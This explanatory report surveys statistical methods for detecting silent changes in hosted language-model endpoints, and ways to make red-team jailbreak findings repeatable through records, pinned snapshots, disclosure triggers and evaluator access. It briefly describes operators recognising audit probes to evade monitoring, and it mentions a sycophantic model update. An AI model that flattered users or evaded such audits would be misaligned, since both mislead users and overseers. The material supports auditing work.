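The Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same fixed prompts for every endpoint, so it doesn't have to search for new ones after each change. It sends 800 short requests, converts each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text) and calculates an energy distance for each prompt:

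`E = 2 × average |X − Y| − average |X − X′| − average |Y − Y′|`

This is the MMD with the signs reversed, because |X − Y| measures the distance between two embeddings, while k measured the similarity between two answers. In tests with hourly checks, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Leshin and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, so these detections are hard to evaluate.

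### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

Someone who has the weights of the advertised model can check whether an endpoint is really serving it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the endpoint and 100 times to their own copy. They score every answer by how far down the model's list of likely tokens its words were, on average (using logarithms). They then work out where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 local ones:

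`r = (local scores below it + U × local scores equal to it) / 100`

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If both models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its values over 100 prompts spread out evenly. If the values cluster, for example near 1, the endpoint's answers are unusual for the advertised model.

The researchers also simulated operators that send only a share of requests to a substitute, and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0% to 100%. Average power was between 86% and 90% when the substitute was the same model with a hidden jailbreak in its system prompt, and between 39% and 64% when it was a 4-bit quantized version. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Model equality testing couldn't reliably detect these 8-bit versions either.

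A trusted copy raises a problem of its own, because an honest host may run the same weights with other settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, try to allow for this. They score each answer by how surprising its tokens are to the advertised model, where surprise is the negative logarithm of a token's probability:

`z = Σ (surprise − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of surprise)`

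Different settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first uses the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit for this count, the researchers ran the model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and picked a number that an honest host would rarely exceed.

In 13 of 16 tests where an operator secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. It flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the method detected the substitution on long answers at most 7% of the time. The researchers also adapted two competing methods, model equality testing and the rank-based test,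 and recalibrated them to tolerate the same range of settings. These versions had zero power in the trials where the researchers ran them, but because they were modified, this doesn't contradict the better results in the original papers.

When the list of legitimate settings left out configurations that penalise repetition, the method flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. Even with the full list, 79% to 99% of audits flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. A customer who wants to know whether they got the right weights would consider that a false alarm, but a red team would want to detect the added prompt because it can determine whether a jailbreak works.

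| Method | What it compares new answers with | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Past answers or a trusted copy | 250 |
| Log-probability tracking | Past log probabilities | 10, for one token each |
| B3IT | Past answers | 15, for one token each |
| Stability Monitor | Past answers | 800, for a few tokens each |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A trusted copy | 100 |
| API-TAIL | A trusted copy | 200 |

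Outside red teams can't use the last two methods on closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude. The other methods require answers saved before the change, so a tester who saved only one successful transcript on Monday has nothing to compare with on Thursday. At best, that tester can start collecting a baseline for detecting the next change.

### Why red teams need probes near their own findings

Most of these methods use general prompts, or even a single letter. That works for changes that affect everything the model does, but an operator can also change how it handles one topic.

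Suppose a red team monitors a system with 500 general prompts, five of which ask about dangerous drug doses. In March the system answers 60% of drug-dose questions and 95% of the others. By May the operator has tightened the rules, and the system answers only 10% of drug-dose questions. The share of all prompts answered falls from 94.65% to 94.15%, or by two or three answers in 500. Chance alone often produces a bigger difference, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag this change only about 6% of the time.

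If the team had instead sent 50 different questions about drug doses, it would have got about 30 answers in March and five in May, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. By the earlier formula for comparing two proportions, about a dozen such questions per date would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The general set would need about 33,000 prompts per date for the same chance.

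In tests on fine-tuned models, training a model on computer code also changed its continuations of Wikipedia passages, because ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights. But a filter or routing rule for one topic may leave all other answers unchanged, in which case prompts on other topics won't detect it.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, show how to test one behaviour directly. They score each answer from 0 to 1, in their case for toxicity, and compare the old and new systems' scores. They fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training. Even for the versions of Llama 3 that had changed least, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

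They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its answers became more toxic. One of these versions was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. An update with an innocent purpose can therefore affect a red team's findings. Richter and colleagues warn, however, that their test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that general prompts never set off. To use the test, a red team would have to replace toxicity with its own judge's score and choose prompts close to its finding, such as the original attack, rewordings of it, the same request with no jailbreak, and harmless questions on the same topic.

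Running general probes alongside these helps with interpretation.

| General probes | Probes near the finding | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | No change large enough for these tests to detect |
| No change | Change | A new filter or a rule about that topic |
| Change | No change | New hardware or settings, or an update that left the finding alone |
| Change | Change | New weights or a new system prompt |

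These readings are only guesses about the cause. In December 2025 the Stability Monitor detected a change at a host called Parasail, and the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably only a change in how a host turned tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Both alarms were correct, but neither gives a red team evidence that the model had become safer or more dangerous. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to trigger a closer investigation.

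### False alarms under constant monitoring

A 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable for one test but not for hourly monitoring. If the tests are independent, an unchanged system has a 71% chance of setting off at least one alarm within a day and will set off about 438 in a year.

One solution is to require much stronger evidence before reporting a change. In the log-probability study, the researchers reported a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. With B3IT, they required the shift to last at least four days. The four-day rule would probably have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI began to roll back about four days after its release.

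Richter and colleagues use a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new batch of scores that the system has changed. After each pair of scores, the gambler's wealth W becomes

`W_new = W_old × (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε`

The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier batches which scores are more typical of the old system. The tolerance ε allows for changes too small to matter. The tester reports a change when W reaches $20. If the system hasn't changed by more than ε, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance that W ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however many times the tester checks. The Stability Monitor combines its results over time in a similar way, which is how it eventually detected the small temperature change.

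This guarantee covers one comparison, so a team that watches 100 endpoints at the same setting should still expect up to five false alarms. Some endpoints also vary so much that a single change is hard to define. When the Stability Monitor tracked the host DeepInfra in November 2025, nearly every check set off an alarm.

### Mixtures of old and new versions

During a gradual rollout, some requests go to the old system and some to the new one, so the measured attack success rate is a weighted average of the two systems' rates. Suppose an update cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%. When the update reaches 10% of requests, the measured rate is still 45.5%, and a tester needs about 1,900 attempts per date to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, compared with about 12 once the rollout is complete.

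Tests that use few requests can easily miss a change that affects only a small share of traffic. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a check of 15 independent requests would have had an 89% chance of including no affected ones. API-TAIL is better at detecting such partial changes because it checks for individual odd answers, but it requires the model's weights.

### Operators who recognise the probes

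An operator could easily spot a monitoring prompt such as the letter "x" sent every hour, and keep answering it with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage the operator's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. An operator can also obstruct the test unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive.

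The rank-based test is harder to recognise because it takes prompts from real conversations and sends each one only once. But Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against an operator who knows exactly how it works.

An operator can probably recognise probes near a red team's finding more easily than any others, because they resemble a known jailbreak. If the team sends the same 20 variants every day, the operator may train a filter on them, and the team will detect a change that its own monitoring caused. One precaution is to write 40 variants, choose 20 at random for daily use and hold back the rest. After an alarm, the team can use the unused 20 as the fresh prompts in the comparison described earlier.

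## Recording, pinning and access that make results repeatable

If the tester in the Monday and Thursday example had recorded more than one prompt and one reply, a second team could check most of the possible explanations for the failed repeat.

### The record of a finding

Each item in the table addresses a source of variation from the earlier sections. The control prompts in the last row should keep giving about the same results unless the system has changed more broadly.

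| What to record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The exact inputs and the full transcript, including earlier turns | Whether the second team sent the same thing |
| The model name requested and any version code returned | Whether an alias now points to another snapshot |
| The date, with start and end times | Whether an update or gradual rollout was under way |
| The app or API, the host and the region | Whether filters, system prompts or servers differ |
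| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Whether sampling or the length of reasoning differs |
| The account's age, stored memories and earlier attempts | Whether memory affected the result |
| The tools available and what they returned | Whether search results or files have changed |
| Every attempt, including failures | Whether chance explains the difference |
| The judge, its version and its instructions | Whether the scoring has changed |
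| Results on control prompts | Whether the change goes beyond this attack |

Testers can't always choose the settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a program sets the temperature to anything but the default. Testers therefore can't repeat an attack at temperature 0 on those models, and the record should state that the default applied.

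*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how an incomplete record can leave a change in results unexplained. Facchini had language models act as venture capital investors and gave them the same startup pitch from founders who differed only in name and university. The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Only one of the four original models was still available under its old name through the same route, the OpenAI snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. In 2025 it offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, and a year later the gap was €12,966. Facchini can't explain the change because the 2025 responses don't record which model answered. The original prompt survives only because Facchini kept the files containing its exact text.

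Recording times is useful even within one session, because a tester who has only a date and an average can't check whether results changed during the run. In September 2026, the same university effect in another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half of the run to 0.42 in the second, though the rise isn't statistically significant once Facchini corrects for the number of comparisons. Five weeks later, the effect was 0.17 for the whole run.

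### Twelve successes in May and three in August

Suppose a tester runs one attack on an AI system 50 times in May, with the same goal and a fresh account each time, and it succeeds 12 times (24%). In August the tester runs it another 50 times on the system with the same name, and it succeeds three times (6%).

The general form of the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with each result:

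`[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)`

Here p is the measured rate, n is 50 and z is 1.96. The 95% interval runs from 14.3% to 37.4% for May and from 2.1% to 16.2% for August. The two intervals overlap slightly, but overlap is a poor test of whether the rates differ.

Fisher's exact test compares the two months directly. If the date made no difference, the 15 successes would be scattered at random over the 100 attempts. The test calculates how often a random split into two groups of 50 would be at least as uneven as 12 and 3:

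`P = 2 × Σ C(50, k) × C(50, 15 − k) / C(100, 15), for k = 0 to 3`

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is 0.023, so chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in 43. The drop is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32. The attack probably works less often than before, though the data don't show by how much.

The tester needs the rest of the record to interpret the drop. Suppose the tester also sent 100 harmless questions on the same topic in both months and counted how many the system answered.

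**The controls stayed stable.** The system answered 92 of the 100 control questions in May and 91 in August, with the same judge. This makes a general increase in caution an unlikely explanation. A filter or further training that targets this kind of attack fits better. The controls don't rule out other changes, because with so few questions the true difference could be anywhere from a 9-point fall to a 7-point rise. Testing new variants of the attack would help show whether the operator has blocked only the original wording.

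**The controls shifted.** The system answered 92 questions in May and only 70 in August, a difference that chance would almost never produce. It now refuses more on this topic in general, or something in the tester's own setup has changed. The attack kept 25% of its original success rate, while the controls kept 76% of theirs. To test whether the attack really declined more than the controls did, the tester can compare the two ratios on a logarithmic scale:

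`z = [ln(3/12) − ln(70/92)] / √(1/3 + 1/12 − 2/50 + 1/70 + 1/92 − 2/100) = −1.80`

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence that the attack's success rate fell proportionally more than the rate for ordinary questions is weak. The drop from 12 to 3 looked fairly convincing by itself. The comparison assumes that extra caution would reduce both rates in the same proportion, which may not be true. The tester can report that the attack works less often, but shouldn't attribute this to a fix for the attack.

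**The judge is different.** The controls are stable, but a different model scored the August replies because the original judge, a hosted model, was withdrawn by its operator in July. The tester should have the new judge rescore the saved May replies. If it finds 11 successes, the comparison is 11 to 3 (p = 0.04), and most of the drop remains. If it finds only 5, the comparison is 5 to 3 (p = 0.72). Most of the apparent drop then came from the scoring, and 50 attempts per month are too few to show whether the system also changed. A tester who saved the count of 12 but not the replies can't tell which case applies.

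Researchers can detect a change in the judge by having it score the same set of human-labelled replies at every test. Because the replies stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The record should also include the judge's instructions. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* warns that editing them can change a study's conclusions. It recommends saving the raw outputs, the judge version, the processed records and the final tables, each linked to the next, so that readers can trace a published figure back to the replies behind it.

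### Drift-audit artifacts

Few readers of a published attack will have time to rebuild its whole test. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, argues that the conference should require a smaller package, called a "drift-audit artifact", from every paper whose main claims rely on a hosted model.

The artifact has three components. The first is a small set of probes that check invariants, which are properties that should hold however the model words its answer. For example, a reply should follow a requested data format, or the model should call the right tool or refuse a certain request. The second is provenance metadata, a machine-readable description of what the researchers tested. The third is a script that reruns the probes at a limited cost and reports any change.

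With such an artifact, a second team could check whether the system has changed before repeating the attack. If the refusal probes now give different results, a failed repeat is weak evidence against the original paper. If all the probes still pass, a mistake in the attack code becomes a more plausible explanation for the failure. However, the probes would miss a filter that reacts only to this attack unless some of them closely resemble it.

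The artifact can't bring back the old system, so it mostly helps with diagnosis. The position paper predicts that results would replicate more reliably and that researchers would find out faster why a result had stopped reproducing. A conference that adopted the rule could test both predictions. The proposal also calls for operators to provide version numbers that change when behaviour changes, and machine-readable changelogs. Without these, the metadata can include only what the operator chooses to reveal.

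### How long a snapshot lasts

Testers can repeat an attack on the same weights only while the snapshot remains available. The table compares the notice companies promise before retiring a model with the notice they gave in actual cases. Facchini collected most of these figures, and the dates for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 match the companies' own lists.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice in one case |
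|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models | `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`: 3 months, until 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models | `mistral-large-2411`: 3 months, until 31 May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | `gemini-2.0-flash`: 3.5 months, until 1 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 61 days, until 5 August 2026 |

A tester who attacked Claude Opus 4.1 in May 2026 could not have repeated the attack through Anthropic's API in late August. OpenAI gives three months' notice before retiring its chat variants and may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It reserves the right to shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason for the short notice on GPT-4.1. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model, and the companies' promises are in documentation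 they can edit. Facchini was the only person who classified the documents, with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better terms.

Some model names also keep working after the provider replaces the model. As DeepSeek did with V4 Flash, Google has redirected requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to the newer `gemini-3.8-flash` since 8 October 2026. Google discloses this in its changelog but not in the API response.

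Even while a snapshot is available, it pins only part of the served system, as Anthropic acknowledges for its own models. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code returned with an answer, was meant to reveal changes in the rest of the system. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, using one account and one prompt at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Each of the four dated snapshots they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a snapshot's answers.

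OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, and servers with many different codes may behave identically. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a security claim "unbound" if nobody can later use the model's name to recover the system the claim was about. An unbound claim may still be true of the system the testers attacked. Their strongest remedy is attestation, in which the operator runs the model in a protected area of the hardware. The hardware computes a code from the weights and serving configuration, then signs each answer with a key tied to that code. A tester who kept signed answers from May could check whether answers from August came from the same weights and configuration. Attestation needs the operator's cooperation and substantial engineering work, and it offers no protection if the operator controls the whole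 signing process and cheats.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and it hopes to make past models available again at some point. For now, the promise keeps later tests possible but doesn't give outsiders a right to run them. It also covers only the weights, not the filters or system prompt, so a revived model might comply with an attack that the old service would have blocked.

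### Which changes an operator should disclose

Current laws don't clearly settle when an operator has to announce a change. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds detail to the AI Act's duties, with measures for documenting models, monitoring them and reporting updates. However, Abraham and Bucknall point out that these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without defining either term. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power in its guidelines, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning, and adding a new filter or system prompt takes hardly any computing power. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose and justify a "substantial modification", which raises the same problem of definition.

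Under the AI Act, a company that offers a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, has to monitor it throughout its life. This applies even when the system is built on another company's general-purpose model, and by Facchini's reading, the Act sets no notice period for changes to that model. The model's developer can therefore change it without warning the company that has to monitor the system.

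Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace the vague wording.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
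| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the reasoning budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would probably help red teams most, because it applies even if nobody has measured a change in behaviour. Anthropic chose to announce the classifier it added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, but the proposal would have required it to. In the May and August example, a log entry for a new filter in June would give the tester a specific explanation to investigate.

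Abraham and Bucknall offer numerical thresholds only as illustrations, so someone would still have to choose real ones. An operator could tune its system to stay just below the threshold on a known set of prompts while changing its behavior on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders a private set, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem.

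Disclosure also achieves little if testers aren't allowed to check it. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere prohibits benchmarking, while others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid customers to use the service to develop competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

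Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour that would legally protect people who benchmark a system in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the operator within a set period. Red teams would need slightly broader protection. They deliberately try to obtain content that the operator's rules forbid, so a safe harbour for benchmarking alone might not stop the operator from closing their accounts.

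### Four forms of access

How much of a result a tester can repeat or explain depends largely on the kind of access they have.

| Form of access | What it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Repeating the attack on whatever the operator serves today | The old system and the cause of a change |
| Frozen research endpoint | Repeating the attack on the same weights, filters and system prompt for an agreed period | Logs, training data and the system that users have now |
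| Supervised access to weights and logs | Running old versions, switching off filters and finding out which server answered | Anything the operator withholds |
| Evaluators inside the company | Following changes as they happen and questioning the staff who make them | Excluded data and, for the public, redacted findings |

A frozen endpoint is best for repeating a recorded attack because the operator keeps one complete configuration running for approved testers. OpenAI's published policy comes closest to offering one. Under that policy, some developers may be able to reserve dedicated capacity, through a commercial arrangement with the sales team, to keep using a model after its shutdown date. The policy doesn't promise to freeze the filters.

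Supervised access makes a diagnosis possible, for the reasons Casper and colleagues gave, but outsiders have to trust the supervised team's account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how a team can deal with this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. It saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages omitted from the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark every place where its conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see. A red team with access to logs could mark its own conclusions in the same way.

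### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

On 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating for strict control over publications, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed three days later. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

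Both companies have since signed agreements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
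|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Offices, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

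Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get employee-level access. That seems right, judging by the published terms. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise with METR, though its other partners have less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

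Anthropic's first named partner was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for that work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

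These agreements could produce better diagnoses than any black-box test. Apollo, for instance, can compare checkpoints and examine their training data. But OpenAI's first assessments concern how models behave during training and inside the company. The published terms give ordinary outside testers no way to have an independent team rerun a jailbreak on the version they attacked. METR also can't see customer data, which could keep it from examining a customer conversation in which the model failed.

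### The operators' objections

Operators have good reasons for not doing all of this, most clearly when a fix is urgent. An operator who learns of a working attack that extracts dangerous material should block it within hours, without waiting for an evaluation or notice period to end. That is a reason not to require permission in advance, but the operator can still keep a record. Under the component trigger, the operator could deploy a filter first and log the change afterwards. Emergency exceptions need some check, such as a duty to state the reason later, or operators could use them for ordinary business decisions.

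Keeping a frozen version with a known weakness online is risky, because anyone who gains access to the endpoint has a working attack. It's also expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. An operator could instead store the complete configuration offline, including the weights, filters, prompts and serving software, and start it only for a supervised test. For the most dangerous capabilities, even supervised testing may be too risky to open to outsiders. The operator's own staff would then have to run the recorded attack, and the outside tester would have to trust their result.

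Logs create a different risk because they contain users' private conversations. But for most red-team findings, the logs come from the tester's own account, and the tester can consent to their use. An operator could let testers mark a session in advance, then keep the full record of that session for a year without touching other users' data. This wouldn't help when the failure happened to a customer. During the Claude bugs of August 2025, privacy rules slowed down even Anthropic's own engineers, though protecting privacy may justify the delay.

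Detailed version data could also help attackers. If an operator announced that it had replaced a particular filter, attackers would know when to retry old prompts, and competitors might learn something useful too. An operator could avoid most of this by returning an arbitrary code with each answer that changes whenever any component changes. Testers could see whether two answers came from the same configuration without learning what it contains. Attackers would gain fairly little, since they can already detect many changes with tests that cost a few dollars a year. The operator could give the details behind each code to auditors immediately and to the public after a delay. Until the public release, a tester would know that something had changed between May and August, but not whether it was the filter or the weights.
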